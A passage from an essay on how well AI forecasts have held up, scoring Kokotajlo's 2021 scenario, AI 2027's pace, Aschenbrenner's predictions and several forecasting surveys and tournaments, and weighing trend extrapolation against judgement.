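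The evaluation also multiplies correctness by difficulty to measure "smartness". A correct prediction can earn at most 6 points (2 × 3) if it extrapolates a trend, but up to 10 if it doesn't. The score therefore rewards riskier predictions and can't show which method is more accurate. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's collaborator.

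Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two of the three predictions that most impressed the grader. Google's Gemini Ultra had used about that much in 2023, so fourfold yearly growth would have given about 2 × 10²⁶ for 2024. xAI's Grok-2, released that year, used only about 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo's prediction of a pause was more accurate than the trend for that year, though Collier points out that companies did train some larger models. Growth then resumed, and in 2025 Grok 4 used roughly ten times Kokotajlo's figure.

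Kokotajlo's worst miss was AI propaganda. He expected governments and political campaigns to train models on what changed people's opinions, and companies to build chatbots that nudged users towards approved views. He predicted that by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia would each control a separate part of the internet, and most people would stay in one part. He told Collier that he had basically missed this. In 2021 he thought technology companies were increasingly moderating political speech, and he assumed they would continue with better tools. Instead they moderated less, and some changed sides.

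This prediction was also an extrapolation, but of a social tendency that nobody had measured and that a handful of executives could reverse. It is also hard to check, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or negligible.

He also expected new chip factories too soon. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He wrongly expected developers to build AI agents by training language models on games. They used coding, mathematics and web-research tasks instead. Kokotajlo admits that he should have estimated how much it would cost a model to process video and how little revenue it would bring. The grader had the impression that his technical claims were more accurate than his social ones.

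Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is famous partly because its predictions did well, so a fair test of scenario writing would include every scenario written that year. He asked critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021. Without such stories to compare, nobody can calculate how much better he did than another informed writer would have.

### *AI 2027* and its pace

Kokotajlo never published his draft of the next chapter, which was set in 2027 and ended with AI taking over. In April 2025 he and a new team published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic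 progress, and by the end of the year AI surpasses people at every task. The story then splits into two endings, one where the race continues and one where it slows down.

The team held about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 it relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027 it relied more on judgement, because it expected AI to change the trends themselves. It thought progress that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

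The title of *AI 2027* gives the mode of the team's forecast, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, described it in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, so the team expected reality to move somewhat more slowly.

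To measure how much more slowly events are moving than in the scenario, the team estimates a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after two to three months, but OpenAI got there in October, after about six. That is a pace of between a third and a half, and the team put it at 44%.

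The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The largest benchmark shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The team expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

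The overall figure depends on how one averages. Across all fifteen of the team's predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The team thought these similar predictions should not dominate, so it preferred to average by category first, which gives 58–66%.

If progress continues at a constant 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months from its publication to January 2027 become about 32. Events set in January 2027 would then happen in December 2027, and those set at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team estimated that the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

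The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and advertisements presented them as personal assistants, though few people used them. The team conceded that one of these predictions was easy because the training methods involved already existed when the scenario came out. It also gave some credit to predictions that were right in spirit. For example, coding agents worked more independently, but few people instructed them through office chat programs. The clearest miss was the top American company's lead over its rivals, which was 0–2 months instead of the predicted 3–9.

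### A graphing error and a changed baseline

Whether METR's time horizons kept pace with the forecast depends on the baseline. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve. The two baselines differ because the published graph contained an error.

The AI Futures Project reported both figures. But readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve, and forecasters can nearly always improve a forecast once the results are in. The 0.66 is therefore the fairer score for the published forecast, though the 1.04 is more useful for deciding whether to keep using the model.

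Baselines also explain the lowest score, 17%, which was for how much AI speeds up software research. By February the team had concluded that AI helped less in April 2025 than they had thought at the time. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of the scenario, so there seemed to have been almost no progress. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on a Second Thoughts article (2026) that the speedup had risen about as steeply as expected but was lower throughout.

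In August the team graded the scenario again and put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a company would have an automated coder by mid-2027. The two gradings are not quite comparable, because the team had dropped old predictions from the second, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that it had missed. Revenue had also kept rising and was by then ahead of the scenario.

The August grading found two large misses outside technology. In the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, China merges its AI companies and prioritizes computing power for them, but China had done neither. The chapter was close on technology, with Chinese models six months behind American ones in the scenario and about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other miss was on how much AI matters to ordinary people. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, and the team called this its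 biggest error, though it suspected that a different survey would have shown one.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. The scenario's text suggests a smaller lead. In it, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms, so for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve about 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). OpenBrain's algorithmic speed-up rises from two to three times around January 2027, two or three months after METR's assessment.

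On either calculation, the item that scored worst in February was ahead of the scenario by November. Some of that change must be real, because Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster. But nobody can observe the speed-up from AI directly, and both verdicts relied on estimates, so part of the change may be measurement error.

### Who does the grading

Kokotajlo's team has an interest in a good score and graded loosely worded predictions generously, though its numerical grading was in some ways harsh. Outsiders have reached similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) examined a forecast that by August 2025 AI would score 65% on a test of using ordinary computer programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later. The test's makers had revised it in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.

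*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the AI 2027 team, follows 53 predictions. In April it counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The confirmed, ahead and on-track predictions make up 51% of the total and 87% of the 31 with a definite verdict, and either figure could be reported as the headline result. The tracker uses the team's own grading as a reference point, so its agreement with the team is weaker evidence than it seems.

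The tracker's author believes that risks are arriving before the capabilities expected to produce them. Most capability predictions were behind schedule, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, about a year before a comparable model appears in the scenario. If the author is right, events are not happening in the order the scenario's team expected, so no single pace describes them.

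A commenter at Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge discontinuity after that. Accurate predictions about the first are weak evidence for the second. In reply to a similar argument, Lifland said that evidence about the discontinuity will appear before it happens, though it will need careful interpretation. METR's assessment is evidence of this kind, but it concerns only the automation of AI research, as Tadepalli objected.

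### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which argued over 165 pages that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He projected that training compute would grow by half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms would add another half, so effective compute would grow tenfold each year. He expected further gains from letting models use tools and think for longer. He also predicted that the US government would respond by taking over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028.

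A scorecard from June 2026 grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions.

| Prediction | Verdict after two years |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Compute and algorithms each improve by about half an order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than he projected |
| Open-source AI fades and American secrets give a lasting lead | Wrong |
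| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A US government AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The scorecard's author acknowledges that the verdict on open-source AI depends on how the prediction is read. Open models had not faded, since they were only three to six months behind the best ones, but the best models were still proprietary. The author graded the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's advice to guard the laboratories' secrets depended on it.

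Revenue is also disputed. In March 2026, *How did Leo do*, an evaluation for which Claude did most of the analysis, named revenue his clearest miss, because he had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous count was $60 billion. But three months remained, and he had expected revenue to double every six months. At that rate, $60 billion in March becomes about $85 billion by the end of June.

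*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) divides his predictions by subject. Those about technology and infrastructure had mostly come true or gained support by May 2026. Months before OpenAI released o1, he foresaw that models would improve by using more computation on each answer. He also foresaw that electricity would limit new data centres. His political predictions had mostly failed so far. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions on AI, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports. The essay concludes that scenarios with specific dates work for processes that follow regular curves and fail where coalitions and elections decide the outcome.

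Kokotajlo's misses on propaganda and China fit that conclusion, but some of the best technical predictions in both works did not come from extrapolating a trend. Both men predicted that models would think for longer before answering, and they based this on what engineers could do next and had strong reasons to do.

### The conjunction problem

Every detail added to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is

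0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. At 95% each it is still only 60%. People often feel the opposite, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although every case of the longer story is also a case of the shorter one.

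Steps in a real scenario are seldom independent, which can make the whole scenario more likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progresses quickly. If it does, each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of all ten is about 48%, compared with about 11% if the steps were independent. Kokotajlo's method, in which each year builds on the one before, suits such linked events, but a story with dozens of details is still almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

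Some scenarios depend more on their details than others. Kokotajlo expected agents to come from training on Diplomacy. They came from training on code, but his forecast of useful assistants in 2026 still held up. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project is more fragile because it requires AGI to arrive soon, to decide military power, and to be something engineers can control. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares this to a series circuit, in which one failed component cuts off the current.

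The conjunction problem also applies to forecasts that don't look like stories. Wack called the oil industry's usual outlook a "three-miracle" scenario because cheap and plentiful oil required improbably large discoveries, producers willing to drain their fields to suit their customers, and no wars or accidents to interrupt supply. A smooth line on a chart did not show these conditions, and writing them out made clear how unlikely it was that all three would hold.

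### An improbable story as a yardstick

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. Lifland describes the same trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and thinks a detailed hypothesis is worth having even when it is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out the steps can expose a gap in a future that seemed plausible, or show that a future he had dismissed makes sense. It can also raise new questions. While writing the 2021 story, he wondered for the first time how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings.

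The AI Futures Project uses *AI 2027* mainly to measure AI progress. The team compares events with the scenario's detailed path, estimates how fast reality is moving along it, and adjusts its forecast. The scenario can serve this purpose even if many of its details are wrong. A forecast that only gives 2027 as the date for AGI offers much less to check before then.

The yardstick works only if events come in roughly the expected order and at a fairly steady pace. The February pace of 65% averaged items as different as research speed-up, at 17%, and revenue, at more than 100%. The team's adjusted dates from that month ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, but by November all its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A scenario about accelerating progress is hard to use in this way because the team expects the pace it measures early on to change.

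## Tests in which the same people made both kinds of forecast

Scenario writers choose which parts to extrapolate and which to imagine, so it is hard to tell whether an error came from the method or the subject. Collections of old forecasts have the same weakness, because method, subject and forecaster changed together. A cleaner test is to ask the same people one list of questions on the same day, all with the same deadline. Their knowledge and optimism are the same for every question, so any consistent difference in accuracy must come from the questions.

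These lists mix quantities that have past data, such as test scores, with events and social changes that don't. People answer almost every question by judgement, even if some look at a trend first, so the lists mainly show which targets are hard to forecast. To compare methods, a researcher also has to score a fitted trend line on the numerical questions.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast eleven outcomes for 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

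| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
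| OpenAI's rating of cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| Its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Its rating of persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% likely | No verdict |
| Its rating of model autonomy rises to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
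| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and within 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers later updated the figures they showed. It is much easier to forecast a rise to 40% from 24% than from 2%.

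Cybench was the one benchmark that forecasters clearly missed, with a forecast 20 points too low. On the logit scale, they expected only about half of the actual rise. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that some people had ignored the trend and argued that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The most striking miss was on revenue, where this unusually bullish group forecast about half the true figure. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so in a fast-growing company it is well above the year's total. Some forecasters may have confused the two, but of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the yearly total. The starting figure mattered more. Forecasters saw OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total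 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure they saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

The forecasters also expected public concern to rise more than fourfold, but it rose by less than 50%. That increase would be about two people in a poll of 1,000, so extrapolating from earlier polls would have been more accurate because it would have predicted little change.

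The four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were the only ones about events. Three had an answer, and the median forecasts earned Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to show that people forecast events badly. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The forecasts erred on biological risk, where OpenAI's rule gave a model a high rating if it could help experts invent a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training make a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely and paid too little attention to the second.

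People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about as accurate overall.

### Cotra's two rounds

Ajeya Cotra entered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and finished third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because o3 came out a week after she answered. She forecast revenue of $17 billion and was somewhat too high on public concern. In previous years she thought she had made the usual error attributed to forecasters, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI would be. This time she did the reverse.

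Cotra's forecasts for 2026 covered both numerical measures and tasks described in words. Some of the numerical forecasts were close to pure extrapolation. She forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Others needed more judgement, such as her forecast of $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She also gave a 10% chance that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. All these forecasts resolve on 31 December.

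The described tasks came in pairs. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. She scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models and published the results in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task at about 80% | In August | Task at about 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
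| Events | Organise a child's birthday party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make one as good as an acclaimed game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

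Cotra judged progress in mathematics to be well ahead of her forecast, game play and game design a little ahead, and events and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

Her table supports a milder conclusion. If the tasks were independent and her probabilities exactly right, AI would still finish all five easier tasks and at least one harder one by the end of December about one time in five (0.8⁵ × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.22). Scoring early also makes AI look fast, because a success can be counted in August but a failure can't be counted until the deadline. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those.

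Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper was hard to grade. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents still could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the prediction, so she judged that AI had beaten it in spirit.

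Her forecasts for the ten described tasks held up better than her forecast for the time horizon, a number with an existing trend. By early March, the time horizon forecast already looked too low. These results are compatible because, if progress runs twice as fast as expected, an exponentially growing number soon ends up far from its forecast, while yes-or-no answers change only for tasks that were near the borderline. AI still can't organise a wedding, for example. The time horizon therefore gives an earlier warning that a forecaster has the pace wrong, and the tasks are a better guide to what that error means for a particular job.

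In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028, and calculated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four are still working but that his numbers were too low. He also scored other people's forecasts over the same 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

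### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran for four months in 2022 and closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how they worked through four stages, partly in teams, and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. When the institute assessed the forecasts in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

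The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
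| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Simple extrapolation would have done well on MMLU. Extending the 2020–22 rise on the logit scale gives about 90% for the end of 2024, and OpenAI's o1 had passed that level by September 2024. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about even odds in August 2023 that the score would exceed the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecast.

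MATH is harder to judge. Steinhardt reports that the experts' median forecast for 2024 was about 80%. The outcome was 94.8%, according to a Metaculus question about the same test, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021). Extending the jump from 7% to 50% on the logit scale gives 99.8%. That is 5 points too high, while the experts were 15 points too low, but the experts were closer when the error is measured in logits. A line through two points, one of them a sudden jump, is a poor test of extrapolation, and no comparable series existed for the olympiad.

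Some superforecasters had not noticed the jump to 50% on MATH, so in the tournament's first stage their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. They raised their forecasts later.

The forecasters deliberately departed from the trend on spending. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training run to grow by an average of 6–11% a year to 2050, and experts by 6–20%. Epoch AI's extrapolation assumed 34–91%. The teams wrote that costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that at the growth rate OpenAI had measured in 2018, costs would soon have exceeded what any company could pay. They were right that the 2018 trend had broken, but they assumed the pause after it would last, and spending rose sharply soon afterwards. Even at 11% annual growth, the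 superforecasters' estimate of $35 million for 2024 would have reached only about $43 million by 2026, when the largest runs cost hundreds of millions.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though predicting no change would have been badly wrong on the MATH benchmark.

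The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about 32 times the actual amount. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that judgement always underestimates progress would have made them worse.

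### A trend model against a direct answer

The tournament also provides both kinds of forecast of the same distant event from the same people. Like Cotra's 2020 report, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model calculates when transformative AI will arrive from trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, but it estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Hadshar and the institute put the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithms into the model and kept its other inputs unchanged. They then compared the result with forecasters' direct answers in a later survey.

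| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' two figures differ by a factor of 14. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the survey question was about a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, while the model estimates when AI will match people at a task that could transform the economy. The forecasters might also have rejected the model's other inputs or its whole approach. Nobody can score either figure yet, but a small change in the question also changed the direct answers a lot. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that passes four specific tests, including a two-hour Turing test, was 2060, yet they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070.

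### Longer lists of questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a single prediction. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the 69 that had an answer by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

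The forecasts showed no overall bias because the users' errors cancelled out. They had underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated hardware and paper counts, and forecast slightly too high values for the economic indicators. Average bias is therefore a poor way to judge forecasters. Prieto doubts that the pattern shows real-world effects lagging behind test scores, since some of the other measures had little to do with AI. The hardware questions, for instance, included the total speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The AI Digest forecasters later made nearly the opposite errors, forecasting benchmark scores well but revenue far too low.

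Metaculus has compared its record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI with its record on 88 numerical ones. Its analysts score a numerical forecast by calculating the Brier score for the probability it gives to a value below each possible threshold, then averaging those scores. The community's forecasts scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, 17% better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They scored 0.096 on numerical questions, 44% better than the 0.172 for treating all allowed values as equally likely. This is direct evidence that people forecast numbers better than events, but some of the advantage may come from the baseline. The question writer sets the range of allowed answers, and a range that is too wide worsens the baseline's score, which makes other forecasts look more skilful.

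The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018, mostly events described in words with a twelve-month deadline. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 graded predictions were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. Of the 2025 predictions, 2 were hits, 5 were partly right and 3 were misses.

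The authors say they predict the technology and its builders better than they predict dealmakers and governments. With half credit, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on both investment and geopolitics. However, they made only four predictions each on investment and geopolitics, and they scored 67% on policy, which also concerns governments. Their combined score for policy and geopolitics was 55%, not far below research. They also did poorly on hardware, at 44%, partly because they predicted chip-company mergers that never happened.

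Many of the predictions that missed their deadlines came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, and by 2022 it had. The authors grade their own predictions. They chose unlikely events on purpose but didn't state probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether a 48% success rate is good.

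### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is surveying a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, over three years about both events and quantities. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the fourth round covered AI's effect on its own development, as well as technology companies' valuations and hiring. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round asked about the arrival of AGI and near-term growth in METR's time horizon. That round also repeated, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, so the institute can see how the panel's view has changed long before the forecasts can be scored.

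Even some of the panel's nearer questions are hard to settle. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, compares current AI with people who last answered the test's questions in 2024, using a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. It also had to correct an early report after a reader pointed out that it had misinterpreted a question. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the question asked people to predict other panelists' views rather than give their own.

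### Short deadlines and selected forecasters

Most of these tests cover a year or two. Prieto found no sign that accuracy was lower on questions due in about two years than on those due within one, but such short periods can't show whether accuracy falls over ten years. A short test also gives an advantage to anyone who starts from the latest figure and changes it a little.

The five benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey are closer to one or two independent tests, because one strong model can raise the scores on all five benchmarks at once. A forecaster who correctly guessed that reasoning models would improve quickly in 2025 would have done well on most of them.

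The AI Digest forecasters predicted benchmark scores much better than the superforecasters of 2022, but the two groups differed in background and in when they answered. The AI Digest forecasters came from people who already followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, while the superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on politics and economics. The AI Digest group also answered two years later, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made clear how fast scores could rise. Separating the effect of skill from that of the date would require putting the same questions to both groups at once, as the institute's panel now does with experts and superforecasters.

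The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. In the questions resolved so far, the institute found no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how much long-term danger they expected.

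## How to weight the two kinds of forecast today

Fitted trends did best in the collections of old forecasts that have been scored, and in the 2022 tournament extending the current trend did as well as the median of all the forecasters. But many of the questions people care about have no trend of their own, so forecasters use the trend in a related quantity. The right weight for a trend therefore depends on the question, and a forecaster can set it by checking four things.

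### Four checks on a trend

One check compares how long the trend has held with how far ahead the forecast reaches. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, for a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* yearly changes, the share of the expected squared error that comes from not knowing the true growth rate is

τ / (m + τ)

With five years of data, that share is one-sixth for a forecast one year ahead and two-thirds for a forecast ten years ahead. It reaches one half when the forecast covers as many years as the data, which is a sensible point to stop relying mainly on the line. A long series is not enough, though. Amodei and Hernandez had more than five years of data on training compute in 2018, and growth fell below their rate almost at once. The forecasting consultant John Vanston, in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*, adds that the factors behind the trend must be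 well understood and fairly constant.

The metric also has to distinguish between the best systems on the date being forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. These scores are too close to the maximum for anyone to usefully extend the trends. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a year-old benchmark may saturate before a two-year forecast falls due.

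Few independent measurements exist even where a metric still works. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record of AI progress, 52 came from METR. METR's results share tasks and scoring methods, so a bias in one probably affects the others, and a smooth curve through them is weaker evidence than it looks.

A forecaster should then estimate when financial or physical limits will slow the growth, and compare that date with the deadline. A limit that arrives early may still matter little in a short forecast. Training runs could stop getting longer around 2027, which would cut growth in training compute from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. That would lower a one-year forecast by a factor of 1.4 and a six-year forecast by a factor of 7.

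The last check is to count the assumptions needed to get from the trend to an answer to the question. As with the steps of a scenario, the more there are, the less likely they are all to hold. One crude rule is to halve the trend's weight for each assumption. No scored record supports halving over some other fraction, but the rule stops a forecaster from treating an indirectly related trend as if it measured the target.

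### What judgement is for

Sempere suspects that AI forecasters often don't have the right hypothesis in mind, and cites the general failure to foresee the rise of language models. Careful updating doesn't help in that case, because it only shifts probability among the hypotheses forecasters are already considering.

Vanston reports that in 1987 his firm predicted wireless phones would seriously compete with wired ones in the United States by the late 1990s. The country had fewer than a million wireless subscribers in 1988, and most people expected the cost to limit wireless to a minor role. The firm had no long data series to extend and relied on Americans' obsession with mobility. By 2000 there were more than 100 million subscribers. Vanston chose the example himself, so it shows that judgement can identify such a possibility but not how often it does.

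Forecasters also need judgement to see that a trend is about to break. In 1975 Moore used his knowledge of chip design to forecast slower growth before the data showed any slowdown. The AI Digest forecasters who set a trend aside had only an impression that hacking problems were hard, and they forecast too low. Anyone who departs from a trend should be able to say which of its causes will change and roughly when.

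Conversion assumptions come from judgement too, though measurements can narrow them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as roughly what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. It predicts that horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon of one working week therefore does not imply the ability to do what an experienced employee does in a week.

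### Base rates for adoption and jobs

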